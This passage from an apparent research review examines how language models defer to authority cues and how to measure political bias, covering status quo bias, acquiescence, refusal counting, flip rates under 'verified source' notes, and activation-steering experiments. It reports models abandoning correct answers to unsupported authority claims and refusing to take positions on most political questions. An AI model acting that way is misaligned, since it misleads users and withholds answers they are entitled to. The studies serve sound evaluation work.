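The study found little evidence of status quo bias outside policy. It used 11 models and 54,888 prompts in total, including queries about recipes, home heating and cars. The recipe suggestions, 40% of them vegetarian or vegan, showed no strong sign of the bias, and neither did the heating advice, which favored heat pumps 21% of the time. Chatbots were 4.1 times more likely to suggest an electric car to someone whose old car was electric, but the researchers call this result tentative. These queries were not as tightly paired as the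 policy dilemmas, so their null results are weaker evidence than the policy result. A deference test is still most exposed to status quo bias on policy questions, because many official positions are policy recommendations.

The policy dilemmas also can't separate status quo bias from deference. If the turbine pause is already in force, some public body must have approved it, and a deferential model could count that approval as a reason to keep it. A researcher can separate the two by varying an agency's stated view independently of whether the policy is already in force.

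| | Agency recommends the policy | Agency recommends against the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Policy already exists | Both models keep it | Deferential model drops it; status quo model keeps it |
| Policy is new | Deferential model adopts it; status quo model rejects it | Both models reject it |

Two of the four cells distinguish the models. They require a plausible case in which an agency recommends change, such as a regulator asking to scrap one of its own rules, and such cases are common enough. The prompt should give the agency's recommendation without its arguments, since the arguments themselves could change a model's answer.

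Keeping a policy usually means doing nothing, so a preference for inaction would produce the same answers as a preference for existing policy. *CogBias* (2026), a study of cognitive biases in language models, treats the two as distinct, following psychologists who separated them experimentally in the 1990s. A scenario in which a law expires unless the legislature renews it can separate them, because the staffer has to act to keep the existing policy.

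### Agreeing or disagreeing out of habit

In the turbine example, a chatbot that tends to answer "no" would reject both the new pause and its repeal. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) studied this kind of habit in moral advice in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* reports that models endorsed inaction more often than people did and leaned toward "no" even when a question was reworded so that "no" meant the opposite. Rewording a question could therefore reverse a model's recommendation, which did not happen with the human participants.

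Questionnaires made of statements have the opposite risk, because some respondents agree with almost anything, a tendency survey researchers call acquiescence. Törnberg and Schimmel coded the Political Compass and found that agreement counts as right-wing on 36 statements, left-wing on 20, and neither on 6. The imbalance is worst on the social axis, at 25 to 10. A respondent who ticked "agree" on all 62 statements would score (36 − 20) / 62, or about 0.26 points to the right of center. Acquiescence therefore can't explain why models score left on this test, and correcting for it would move them further left.

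The effect on a deference score is easy to calculate. Suppose a model says yes more often than its views warrant, by y percentage points, and the official position affirms a share a of the claims. The habit then changes D by

y × (2a − 1)

If officials affirm 80% of the claims and y is 10 points, D rises by 6 points. For a model that leans toward "no", y is negative and D falls. If officials affirm half the claims, as in the crossed set, y does not change D.

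Balancing the questions corrects the average for a model's habit of agreeing, but asking about every claim in both directions also reveals the habit. A researcher might ask whether approved genetically modified crops carry greater health risks than conventional ones, and in a separate conversation whether they carry no greater risks. A model that agrees both times has shown no view about the crops. Under the strict rule, an endorsement counts only when both answers match the official position. A model answering at random then endorses 25% of official positions, so the baseline for D drops from 0.50 to 0.25.

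### Settling in the middle

In countries with coalition governments, official recommendations often sit near the political center, and a centrist model will agree with them for that reason. Switzerland is a good test case because its citizens vote on specific proposals several times a year, and both the government and the parties publish recommendations. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler, 2026) compared how models answered a general political questionnaire with how they voted on real proposals.

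The questionnaire was Smartvote, whose 75 policy questions help Swiss voters find candidates close to their views. Barmettler gave it to 66 models and compared their answers with those of 184 members of the National Council, the lower house of parliament. He then asked nine leading models to vote yes or no on 48 federal referendums held between March 2021 and March 2026, using the government's voter information in German, French, Italian and Romansh. The main comparison covers eight of these models because Google's Gemini refused too often.

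On Smartvote, the models' agreement with a party fell steadily from left to right, with an average rank correlation of −0.77. On the referendums, the correlation was +0.34, and most models agreed best with the centrist party Die Mitte (the Center). On Smartvote, they agreed with the left-wing Social Democrats 4 points more than with Die Mitte, but on the referendums they agreed with Die Mitte 22 points more. A model's position on Smartvote didn't predict its position on the referendums.

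A preference for the status quo may explain part of the change. Left-wing parties propose more change, so a model that rejects most change will appear to have moved right. Grok voted yes on only 3 of the 48 proposals and Mistral on 8. Grok voted no on 91% of the proposals that progressives supported and 94% of those that conservatives supported, so its votes don't lean to either side. Barmettler suggests that models may endorse progressive principles and then reject specific bills once they involve trade-offs. The answer scales also differed (four options on Smartvote, two on the referendums), which makes the levels of agreement hard to compare, though Barmettler argues that this difference can't reverse the direction of the pattern.

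Barmettler also checked for deference. The models followed the recommendation of the Federal Council, Switzerland's executive, on between 48% and 89% of votes. He attributes this to centrism, because the centrist models agreed with Die Mitte at nearly the same rate. DeepSeek, for example, matched the government 89.1% of the time and Die Mitte 88.4%. But deference would also produce similar rates if the government and Die Mitte nearly always recommended the same vote. Only votes on which the two disagreed can distinguish the explanations, and there may not be many among the 48 votes.

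A model may also look deferential because it remembers the referendum results, since it will then agree with the government whenever the voters did. GPT-5.4 matched the popular result in 97.9% of the referendums. Barmettler found no significant drop on votes held after a model's release, but for two of the models he describes, that comparison rests on eight votes each.

Comparing answers across the four languages is a cleaner test, since the government's position is the same in all of them. GPT-5.4 gave consistent answers across languages on 98% of votes and Mistral on only 50%. Consistency doesn't prove deference, but a model whose answer changes with the language isn't reliably following the government's position.

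A larger study in Sweden also found models in the middle, using a different method. In *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026) asked six models to write essays, speeches, letters and other texts on 107 policy proposals before the September 2026 election. They used 77 writing tasks, with neutral, positive and negative versions of each prompt, and collected 148,302 responses. An AI grader placed each text on a five-point scale from exclusively for a proposal (+2) to exclusively against it (−2), or marked it as a refusal. They then compared the models' average positions with those of Sweden's eight parliamentary parties.

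The Social Democrats were numerically closest to all six models, but no difference between parties was significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Bruinsma says in a statement from Chalmers University of Technology, *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026), that the models often end up toward the middle of Swedish politics.

That middle is partly a product of the scoring. The parties' positions were all 1 or 2 points from zero, so a model that wrote a perfectly balanced text every time would average between 1 and 2 points from every party. All the average distances in the study fall in that range, from 1.45 to 1.92. GPT comes closest to this pattern, writing mostly neutral texts on 77 of the 107 proposals. A model can also average near zero by arguing for a proposal in some texts and against it in others.

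The wording of the proposals also mattered. No model wrote mostly opposing texts on any neutrally framed proposal, but at least some of the "neutral" prompts were tilted, including one that asked for an argumentative essay on why Sweden should adopt the euro. The models other than Grok averaged +0.83 on introducing a third legal gender and +0.79 on repealing the Gender Recognition Act, although the two proposals point in opposite political directions. A tendency to agree with whatever the prompt proposes explains these two scores better than centrism does. Grok opposed the third gender and strongly supported the repeal, which is a consistent conservative position.

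A deferential model can look centrist because its answers on a balanced set of issues average zero on a left-right scale, even though each answer strongly disagrees with one party or the other. A researcher therefore needs to look at the answers issue by issue. It also helps to test official positions that are unpopular with supporters of both parties, such as the safety of genetically modified food. A deferential model should endorse the official finding, while a model whose answers follow the midpoint of public opinion should hedge.

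### Refusals and forced answers

Models also decline to answer, and the usual questionnaire hides this by demanding a choice. Wachter, Radloff and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?*, modeled refusal separately from political lean. They collected open-ended responses to 105 political statements, 105 per statement from each model, and had another model classify each one as a level of agreement or as a preference not to answer. They then fitted item response models, which psychologists use to estimate a respondent's traits and the properties of each test question together. For refusals, the standard form is

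probability of refusing = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(θ − β)))

where θ is the model's general tendency to refuse, β is how strong that tendency must be before the model is as likely to refuse the statement as to answer it, and α is how sharply the statement separates models that refuse often from models that don't. A second stage estimated left-right position from the remaining answers alone.

GPT-3.5 avoided taking a position in 92.55% of its responses and a small Llama model in 55.02%. Versions that Wachter and colleagues had trained to be liberal or conservative did so in less than 13%. They concluded that ordinary models are less ideological than earlier tests had suggested, but avoiding a position on most questions doesn't show that a model is neutral. GPT-3.5's political position was based on about 7% of its responses, which came disproportionately from the statements on which it most often took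 a position.

The study was a pilot on models that are now old, and newer ones can behave very differently. In the Swedish writing tasks, models refused only 0.9% of the time. In Barmettler's referendum test, Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 98% of the short German prompts but only 13% when it received the full voter information. Refusal depends heavily on the task, so a researcher has to measure it for each test.

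How a researcher counts refusals can change the result. Suppose a model is given 50 left-coded official positions and endorses 45 and rejects 5. Of 50 right-coded positions, it endorses 18, rejects 2 and declines to answer 30. If the researcher drops the refusals, both endorsement rates are 90%, so D is 0.90 and P is 0. If refusals count as failures to endorse, the right-coded rate falls to 36%, D falls to 0.63 and P rises to 0.27. Neither method alone shows that the model usually endorses official positions on both sides when it answers, but often declines to answer when they favor the right. Readers can see this only if the report gives the number of endorsements, rejections and refusals for each group.

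Short answers cause a related problem. For the Washington Post's *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, Schaul (2026) asked six models more than two dozen political questions from researchers at Dartmouth and Stanford. He limited answers to 30 words at a ninth-grade reading level and marked by hand whether each contained left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports that 80% of answers from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 contained only left-leaning arguments, compared with 70% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 50% for Gab's Arya, 43% for Claude Opus 4.8, 40% for Grok 4.3 and 7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. OpenAI and Google said they could not reproduce the one-sided answers, and Anthropic objected that the test didn't reflect how most people use Claude.

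A later replication with two of the models got similar results under the original conditions, then relaxed those conditions step by step.

| Conditions | GPT-5.5, left-leaning arguments only | Claude Opus 4.8, left-leaning arguments only |
|---|---|---|
| Original Post test | 80% | 43% |
| No word limit | 62% | 17% |
| No system prompt at all | 34% | 9% |
| No system prompt, fringe questions removed | 16% | 0% |

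For the last row, the replication kept a question only if at least 30% of Democrats favored the left-leaning answer and at least 30% of Republicans favored the right-leaning one. This removed questions such as whether the United States should conquer territory for its resources, where the Post's method counted opposition as left-leaning. The drop between the last two rows therefore reflects a change in the questions, not in the models' behavior.

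Under stricter scoring, GPT-5.5 still showed at least some preference for the left in 72.6% of its answers, even though it gave right-leaning arguments serious attention in most of them. Claude showed such a preference in 29.5%. A model can thus mention both sides and still favor one. Similarly, a model may describe the criticisms of an agency at length and then adopt the agency's conclusion, so a deference grader should score the conclusion separately from the arguments. The choice of questions can also make deference look like partisan lean. On the Post's test, an answer that followed most economists in opposing tariffs counted as left-leaning.

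Researchers use AI graders because open-ended answers require many more judgments than multiple-choice ones. The Post's AI grader agreed with a reporter's labels in 98% of cases. Bruinsma and colleagues had prepared 540 responses for two human coders but hadn't completed that check when they published. Agreement between two AI graders is weaker evidence than agreement with people, because the graders may share the tendency under study. If both treat the official position as neutral, they will agree in mislabeling a deferential answer as "balanced".

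### A protocol for testing

A crossed set of 120 claims, with 40 in each group, can include these controls at a manageable cost.

1. Write every claim in both directions, and count an endorsement only when both answers match the official position. For recommendations, also vary whether the policy exists and whether the agency supports it.
2. Ask each question with no stated asker, then as a progressive Democrat, a conservative Republican, someone who trusts public agencies and someone who distrusts them. Report D and P for each.
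3. Run every prompt three times in fresh conversations. Törnberg and Schimmel found that most of their repeated prompts gave identical answers, so money for further runs is better spent on more claims.
4. Collect both a forced choice and an open-ended answer, the latter without a length limit or a system prompt.
5. Report endorsements, rejections and refusals separately for each group of claims.
6. Have people from both parties grade a random sample of the open-ended answers without seeing the AI grader's labels, and correct or replace the grader if it disagrees with them more on one side's claims than on the other's.

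This comes to 120 × 2 × 5 × 3 × 2 = 7,200 responses per model, not counting the extra versions of recommendations. Törnberg and Schimmel's main experiment had 5,165 per model.

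## Testing whether an authoritative source can overturn a right answer

A model can agree with an official position out of deference or because it has learned the same facts. To tell which, researchers keep a question fixed and change only who endorses which answer. They have mostly used trivia and exam questions, which have known answers and aren't associated with a party, so neither a model's politics nor a dispute over the truth can explain the result.

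### Three versions of one question

The researcher asks each question in three separate conversations: one without a note, one with a short note in which a source endorses the right answer, and one with the same note endorsing a wrong answer. Among the questions the model answers correctly without a note, the flip rate is the share it answers wrongly when the note endorses a wrong answer. The change in accuracy is the model's accuracy on all questions with the note minus its accuracy without it.

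Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly when asked without endorsements. With the wrong endorsements, it abandons 27 of those 60 answers and happens to correct 3 of the 40 it had missed. Its flip rate is 27/60, or 45%, and its accuracy falls from 0.60 to 0.36, a change of −0.24. With the right endorsements, it keeps all 60 and corrects 30 of the other 40, a change of +0.30. The flip rate is better for comparing models that know different amounts, because a model that starts at 0.20 can't lose more than 0.20 in accuracy even if every right answer flips.

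The change in entropy measures how the note affects a model's certainty. If a model gives the options probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy is

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …)

Entropy is zero when one option has all the probability and highest when every option is equally likely. A model that gives the right option a probability of 0.70 and three others 0.10 each has an entropy of 0.94. If an endorsement of a wrong option leads the model to give that option 0.85 and the others 0.05 each, the entropy falls by 0.35 to 0.59, so the model is now wrong and more certain. Entropy doesn't depend on which option is right, so a researcher has to read it together with accuracy.

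### Students, residents and physicians

Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026), in *Who Endorsed It?*, varied the expertise of a person endorsing an answer. They tested eleven open-weight models, none larger than 32 billion parameters, on multiple-choice questions from four datasets: AQuA-RAT (algebra), LEXam (law), and MedMCQA and MedQA (medicine). Each question had nine versions, one plain and eight with a single added line giving a person's title and chosen answer. Four people of increasing expertise endorsed the right answer, and the same four endorsed a wrong one. In medicine, they ranged from a first-year medical student to a board-certified physician. None of them gave a reason, so only their titles could explain differences in influence among the four.

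The clearest pattern came from an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, meaning it was trained on the larger model's outputs. It got 54.3% of the MedQA questions right when asked plainly.

| Endorser | Change in accuracy, right answer endorsed | Change in accuracy, wrong answer endorsed |
|---|---|---|
| First-year medical student | −0.127 | −0.019 |
| Third-year medical student | −0.049 | −0.033 |
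| Chief medical resident | +0.116 | −0.093 |
| Board-certified physician | +0.381 | −0.356 |

Accuracy rose to 92% when a physician endorsed the right answer and fell to 19% when the physician endorsed a wrong one. With the wrong endorsements, average entropy also fell by 0.261. That average includes the questions the model still got right, but there were few of those, so most of the added confidence was probably in wrong answers. *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?* (2025) looked only at questions that models answered correctly without context and wrongly with misleading context, and also found that the models were often highly certain of the wrong answers.

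Mammen and colleagues describe the effect of a first-year student endorsing the right answer as near zero, but their figures show a loss of 12.7 points, which is larger than the loss when the student endorses a wrong answer. Gemma-3-12B and Gemma-2-9B also did worse on MedQA when a first-year student endorsed the right answer, by 9.2 and 8.3 points. Weak evidence for an answer should move a model slightly toward it, but these models moved away, as if a novice's support counted against an option.

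In three other models (Qwen-2.5-14B, LLaMA-3.1-8B and Phi-4), some endorsements of wrong answers raised accuracy. On the algebra questions, a high schooler's wrong answer raised Phi-4's accuracy by 14.2 points and a professor's by 3.5. But without a hint, Phi-4 scored only 18.1%, slightly below the 20% expected from guessing among five options. Mammen and colleagues measured the probability of each answer letter instead of letting the models write an answer, and some models may not have been about to produce a letter at all. A hint ending in a letter could have made them more likely to produce one, regardless of who gave it. Comparing the endorsers with each other avoids this problem because all four versions contain a hint. In that comparison, Phi-4's accuracy falls steadily from the high schooler to the professor.

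Reading off letter probabilities also weakens one of the study's conclusions. Mammen and colleagues conclude that the four models that normally reason at length before answering are about as susceptible as the other seven, but the method gave those four no chance to reason.

*A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy* (Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen, 2026), a follow-up on MedQA with three models, found that a physician's wrong endorsement left Llama-3.1-8B at 15% accuracy, Qwen3-8B at 29% and Gemma-2-9B at 34%. The paper describes these as results on questions the models had answered correctly without a hint, which would make the baseline 100%, but it reports a baseline of roughly 60%, so the true flip rates are unclear. That baseline is also higher than the 31% Llama-3.1-8B scored on MedQA in the earlier study. The earlier study may have used a different version of the model,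 and the follow-up's prompt told the model to give only a letter.

Joswin and colleagues also asked the models to reason step by step, but this didn't reliably keep them from switching to a wrong answer. In one case, Gemma-2-9B worked out the correct urine values for a patient with diabetic ketoacidosis, both with and without a hint that a physician endorsed the wrong option. With the hint, the model chose that option even though it contradicted the values the model had just written down. Joswin and colleagues selected these examples and don't report how often each kind of failure occurred.

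### A note from a "verified source"

Kumar and Chopra, whose comparison of sources with users appears in the first section, tested eight models, including three closed ones. Each trivia question had two options, and the model had to answer in a short sentence instead of with a letter. The note from the "verified source" gave no evidence for its answer.

| Model | Wrong when asked plainly | Flip rate |
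|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.20 | 9.4% | 87.5% |
| OLMo-3.1 | 53.2% | 82.9% |
| OLMo-2 | 18.2% | 82.8% |
| GPT-OSS | 22.9% | 65.4% |
| Gemma-4 | 10.0% | 62.9% |
| Qwen3.5 | 25.1% | 44.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 7.9% | 44.7% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 3.1% | 0.6% |

Gemini-3.1-Pro almost never flipped, and Kumar and Chopra treat this as a real difference because the same prompts moved the other seven models. However, their software could read only about 77% of Gemini's replies, compared with at least 91% for every other model, and the flip rate excludes the rest. High general ability doesn't explain the resistance, since GPT-5.4 and Grok-4.20 also answered more than 90% of the questions correctly but flipped on 45% and 88% of those, respectively.

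The wording of the note mattered a great deal. Kumar and Chopra gave the five open-weight models a graded series, from "One source suggests" through "It is strongly suggested" to the verified source. In every model, the hedged wording caused the fewest flips and the verified source the most, though the wordings in between didn't always fall in order. Gemma-4 gave wrong answers 10% of the time with no note and about 13% with the hedged note, so merely naming a wrong answer had little effect. The rate was 21% with the assertive note and 66% or 67% with two versions of the verified source. But "verified" conveys more than status, because it also implies that somebody checked the answer, which would be good evidence if true.

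On a matched set of 1,024 questions, Kumar and Chopra compared the effect of the authoritative source with that of a user who claimed to be an expert. The source raised Grok-4.20's rate of wrong answers by 79.6 points, while the user raised it by 0.8. In GPT-5.4, the source raised the rate by 34.5 points and the user lowered it by 3.1. GPT-OSS and Gemma-4 also followed the source far more than the user. The gap was much smaller in Qwen3.5 and OLMo-3.1, where the user's effect was 85% and 75% as large as the source's, and OLMo-2 responded similarly to both. Any training against sycophancy that made the closed models resist users didn't stop Grok-4.20 and GPT-5.4 from deferring to the source.

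The two prompts differed in more than the speaker. The source's claim was unhedged, while the user was only "pretty sure". The note also came before the question, and the user's claim came after it. This order probably didn't create the gap, because *Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering* (2026) found that moving an authority's claim from before the question to after it raised deference in all five models tested. The order should therefore have increased deference to the user.

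The hedging did matter. In three models, Kumar and Chopra attributed the same sentence once to a verified expert source and once to the user. The gap between source and user shrank from 34.8 to 20.1 points in Qwen3.5, from 86.5 to 50.0 in GPT-OSS and from 58.8 to 34.0 in OLMo-3.1. More than half of the gap remained, which supports their claim that the speaker matters. Strangely, the gap shrank to 58% of its former size in all three models, even though the original gaps were very different. Independent replication would be useful, especially since Kumar and Chopra didn't keep the item-level outputs of some later checks.

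Other studies disagree about how much a user's stated expertise sways models. *When Truth Is Overridden* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that it had a negligible effect and that a plain statement of opinion was enough. Joswin and colleagues attribute this to the study's design, in which users described their skill level instead of giving a professional title and often had expertise unrelated to the question. They also suggest that models discount credentials people claim for themselves. That suggestion fits poorly with Wang and colleagues' results, in which first-person opinions swayed the models more than third-person ones.

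In *LLMs Trust Humans More, That's a Problem!*, Li, Guo and colleagues set information from the user against information retrieved from a database. The ranking in their title is the reverse of Kumar and Chopra's. One possible reason is that retrieved passages don't normally come with a claim that someone has verified them. A model might therefore follow users over documents in general but follow a "verified" note over users.

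### Finding and removing a direction

Kumar and Chopra's removal experiment, introduced in the first section, tested whether deference to sources and agreement with users depend on the same internal process. At each layer, a model represents each token (a word or part of a word) as a long list of numbers. Kumar and Chopra recorded this list at a chosen layer and position for many questions. They averaged the lists from prompts with the source's wrong endorsement to get μ_W, and those from the plain prompts to get μ_N. The source direction is the difference, scaled to a length of 1:

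v = (μ_W − μ_N) / ‖μ_W − μ_N‖

To remove the direction while the model answers, they subtracted from each list h the part that lies along v:

h′ = h − (h · v) v

In two dimensions, if v is (1, 0) and h is (3, 4), then h · v is 3 and h′ is (0, 4). This removes the coordinate that the note shifts on average and leaves the rest unchanged. They fitted a user direction in the same way from prompts containing the user's claim. As a control, they fitted an assistant direction from the difference between a model's activations in its usual persona and its activations while role-playing other characters.

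The table gives the change in agreement with the wrong answer, in percentage points, after each removal.

| Model | Direction removed | Wrong answer from source | Wrong answer from user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | Source | −69.6 | −16.8 |
| | User | −10.8 | −41.6 |
| GPT-OSS | Source | −77.5 | +8.4 |
| | User | −9.4 | −16.1 |
| OLMo-3.1 | Source | −64.3 | −37.2 |
| | User | 0.0 | −33.8 |
| OLMo-2 | Source | −65.9 | −46.5 |
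| | User | −2.3 | 0.0 |
| | Assistant | −70.1 | −6.5 |

Deference to the source and agreement with the user are most clearly separate in GPT-OSS, where removing the source direction slightly increased agreement with the user. In OLMo-3.1 they are only partly separate. Removing the user direction did not change deference to the source, but removing the source direction cut agreement with the user by 37.2 points, slightly more than removing the user direction did. Whatever drives deference to sources in that model seems to contribute to sycophancy too.

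The results from OLMo-2, which Kumar and Chopra left out of their causal claim, don't support the separation. Removing the model's user direction had no effect even on agreement with the user. At a different layer, repeated runs of the assistant test gave different results, and Kumar and Chopra haven't found out why.

The successful cases are surprising because the source and user directions are nearly parallel, with cosines between 0.90 and 0.995 (a cosine of 1 means identical directions). For GPT-OSS, the cosine is 0.995, so removing the user direction from the average source shift leaves a remainder only 10% as long. Yet this removal cut deference to the source by just 9.4 points, so nearly all of the note's influence would have to lie in that small remainder. Kumar and Chopra suggest that both directions mostly encode that someone has endorsed an answer, and that a small difference between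 them encodes who did. They present this as an interpretation that their experiments don't isolate.

A second intervention gives the interpretation some support. Kumar and Chopra took the difference between the source and user shifts, removed what the two shared, and added the result to the activations over the words of the cue, without changing the prompt's text. Pushing a source prompt toward the user signal lowered agreement by 11.0 points in Qwen3.5, 30.5 in GPT-OSS and 19.4 in OLMo-3.1, which closed 55–61% of the gap between source and user. Pushing a user prompt toward the source signal raised agreement by similar amounts. They fixed the settings for this intervention before testing it on 512 new questions, whereas for the removals they reported the layer and strength that worked best.

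Vennemeyer and colleagues, whose earlier work Kumar and Chopra cite, found separate directions for sycophantic agreement, sycophantic praise and genuine agreement. A single "sycophancy direction" is therefore unlikely to control deference to sources. Kumar and Chopra tested this with a standard steering method for sycophancy, tuned separately for each model. The method lowered agreement with the wrong source by 10.8 points in Qwen3.5, 3.3 in GPT-OSS and 17.0 in OLMo-3.1.

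### Does the direction work on other tasks?

For the remaining experiments, Kumar and Chopra used an authority direction that averages the shifts from right and wrong endorsements. They fitted it on trivia and removed it while the models answered PIQA, a set of questions about everyday physical tasks. Agreement with the wrong source fell from 57.3% to 4.5% in Qwen3.5, but only from 87.6% to 73.0% in GPT-OSS and from 96.2% to 78.0% in OLMo-3.1. The models did about as well as before on tests of general knowledge and arithmetic, though these tests were so small that they could have missed a loss of 6 to 14 points.

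More seriously, nobody checked whether the models could still learn from a correct source. The authority direction comes partly from endorsements of correct answers, so removing it could make a model ignore good sources along with bad ones.

Adding the direction had the opposite effect in long conversations. In SYCON, a test in which a user repeats a false premise over five rounds, it raised the share of dialogues in which the model gave in from 39% to 91% for GPT-OSS and from 45% to 63% for Qwen3.5. A second AI judge confirmed both increases but found almost no change in the two OLMo models. The GPT-OSS figure probably includes some broken output. In the one steered dialogue that Kumar and Chopra describe, the model fell into repetitive loops, and the judge scored its failure to correct the user as acceptance of the premise.

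The source direction also transferred to other positions in the prompt. When the endorsement appeared in a system message or a block formatted as a retrieved document, removing the direction cut wrong answers by 20 to 31 percentage points in four models. Even before removal, the endorsement had less effect in these positions. Qwen3.5 gave the wrong answer 84.9% of the time with the inserted note, 41.0% with the retrieved document and 26.8% with the system message. Flip rates from inserted notes may therefore overstate how often models would flip in a real search system.

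Some of the recoveries are also doubtful. OLMo-3.1 first gave Barack Obama's birth year as 1961, then changed it to 1959 when the prompt included an endorsement of the wrong answer. When the endorsement was removed, it still wrote 1959 but added the correct year after an answer marker, which the scoring software counted as a recovery.

The method failed in Gemma-4, which flipped on 63% of questions. No tested direction reliably changed whether the model followed the note. One setting produced flips on 10.6% of questions, but on only 1.7% in a rerun. Gemma-4's direction tracked how strong the cue was, but removing that direction lowered agreement with the wrong source by only 2.9 points on trivia. A researcher who finds no working direction can't conclude that the model isn't deferential.

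Joswin and colleagues appear to contradict Kumar and Chopra on whether an average direction works. For each medical question, they subtracted the activations without a hint from those with the physician's hint. Adding this difference back to the plain question reproduced 63–82% of the flips, but the average difference across questions reproduced at most 7%, no better than a random vector. They conclude that the signal depends on the specific question. A simpler explanation is that each difference encodes the letter the physician chose. Adding it would push the model toward that letter, and averaging over questions with different letters would cancel it out. Kumar and Chopra also labeled the options with letters, but their notes endorsed the full text of an answer and the models had to reply with that text, which may be why their average direction worked.

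Joswin and colleagues also claim that the hint erases the model's knowledge of the right answer. They trained a classifier to read the correct letter from the model's activations on plain questions. Its accuracy dropped from above 90% to about 5% on questions where the hint flipped the answer. But when a model answers a plain question correctly, the correct letter is also the one it is about to give. The classifier could therefore have learned to read the upcoming answer, and the drop in accuracy would then show only that the answer flipped. The ketoacidosis example also counts against erasure, because the model still wrote out the correct values.

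### Cues, training and institutions

All these experiments measure how a cue in the prompt changes a model's answer, so they can't detect deference that the model learned in training and shows without the cue. A model that has learned to repeat a health agency's positions will repeat them when asked plainly, and the experiments use that plain answer as the baseline. Gemini-3.1-Pro's flip rate is 0.6%, but it could still defer strongly in its ordinary answers about policy.

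Researchers have compared models before and after post-training to find where the sensitivity to cues comes from, with conflicting results. In *Not Just RLHF*, Kumarappan and Mujoo studied groups of models working together, in which messages from other participants flipped 44–98% of correct answers. Pretrained models from four families showed the same pattern as their post-trained versions, and post-training reduced the problem somewhat. *Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering* found that instruction tuning increased deference. When a single authority's claim followed the question, Llama 3.0 deferred 36% of the time before tuning and 76% after, and Llama 3.1 went from 60% to 85%. Pretraining seems to be enough to produce the sensitivity, but the effect of later training evidently depends on the model or the test.

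The experiments also don't isolate deference to institutions. Kumar and Chopra's source is unnamed, and Mammen and colleagues' physicians are individual experts who don't represent a public body. The kind of authority may matter. In *Belief in Authority*, Choi, Kwon and colleagues gave GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 different kinds of authority in 12-turn discussions. Roles based on expertise, or on being someone others identify with, had more influence than roles based on holding an official position. A health ministry has both expertise and an official position, so a physician's effect on a model is a poor guide to the ministry's.

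To isolate the effect of an institution's name, a researcher could compare three notes that differ only in whether they cite a named agency, an unnamed "verified source" or an ordinary website. If the flip rates were 60%, 58% and 20%, naming the agency would add only 2 points to the effect of the generic label. *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias* introduces AuthorityBench, a benchmark with some of the necessary controls. Its 220,564 prompts combine true and false claims with real and fake citations, and vary the prestige of the publication across four tiers. If such a test were extended to disputed political claims, party preference would again affect the results, so the researcher would again need a crossed item set.

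### Could it be reasonable to flip?

A model that isn't sure of its answer may have good reason to follow a verified source. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) uses Bayesian updating as the standard for a warranted change of answer, and describes factual sycophancy as moving further than the evidence justifies. With two options, the standard is easy to state. Let p be the model's confidence in its own answer, and r the probability that the source endorses the right one. If the source endorses the other option, and its errors are unrelated to the model's, the probability that the model's answer is right becomes

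p(1 − r) / [p(1 − r) + (1 − p)r]

This is below one half whenever r is greater than p, so the model should switch when the source is more reliable than its answer. If the source is right 90% of the time, a model that was 60% sure of its answer should become 14% sure and switch. A model that was 99% sure should still be 92% sure and keep its answer. When Qwen3.5 changed its answer for the third color of the Hungarian flag from green to blue, the switch was reasonable only if it had been unsure of the flag or had good reason to think the source was almost always right.

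Kumar and Chopra's figures allow a rough check on how many of the flipped answers were lucky guesses. A model that guesses between two options is right half the time, so each wrong answer to a plain question implies about one lucky right answer. If w is the share of wrong answers, lucky guesses make up l = w / (1 − w) of the right ones. If a share f of the right answers flipped, then at least (f − l) / (1 − l) of the answers the model knew must have flipped, even if every lucky guess did.

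By this calculation, the note overturned at least 86% of known answers in Grok-4.20, 78% in OLMo-2, 58% in Gemma-4, 51% in GPT-OSS and 40% in GPT-5.4. The minimum for Qwen3.5 is only 17%, so uncertainty could explain most of its flips. OLMo-3.1 did slightly worse than a coin toss on the plain questions, so its flip rate of 82.9% is almost no evidence of whether the note overturned known answers. These minimums would be lower if the models had partial knowledge and guessed better than chance.

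Other evidence also suggests that models take their own certainty into account. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) builds on an earlier finding that models tend to keep well-known facts when a document contradicts them and give up obscure ones. It had eight models rate their confidence from 1 to 5. On obscure questions, the correlation between those ratings and whether the model had known the answer was only 0.134. Models therefore have some sense of what they know, but it is weak, which limits how well they can use confidence to decide when to switch answers.

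Status labels can also sway a model when they carry no real information. In *Status Hierarchies in Language Models*, Barkett (2026) had two copies of GPT-4.1 nano rate movie reviews, then showed each copy the other's ratings. The copy labeled a junior trainee moved toward its partner's rating in 59% of trials, and the copy labeled a senior expert did so in 24%. Neither copy had information showing that the two were identical, so both may have treated the labels as informative. When Barkett paired GPT-4.1 nano with the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo, the weaker model deferred in 78% of trials whichever label it had.

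*Don't Pick a Winner* (Pham Van and Tran, 2026) shows that models often fail to use knowledge they could have used. The study kept each question fixed and changed the facts in the accompanying context. On questions the models could answer correctly without context, a Qwen3.5 model gave the right answer only 8.2% of the time when the context was wrong, and Llama-3.1-8B did so 12.0% of the time. These rates rose to 67.0% and 32.2% when the models first wrote down facts from memory as separate notes and then received those notes along with the context. When Llama failed to give the right answer, it usually declined to answer rather than giving a wrong one, which it did on about 20% of these questions.

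Whether a habit of following sources pays depends on how often they are right. Pham Van and Tran prove that the average score of any fixed rule is a straight line between its score when the context is right and its score when it is wrong. The same reasoning applies to the distilled DeepSeek model, which scored 0.924 with a physician's right endorsements, 0.187 with wrong ones and 0.543 with none. If physicians are right a share s of the time, following them helps when

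0.924s + 0.187(1 − s) > 0.543

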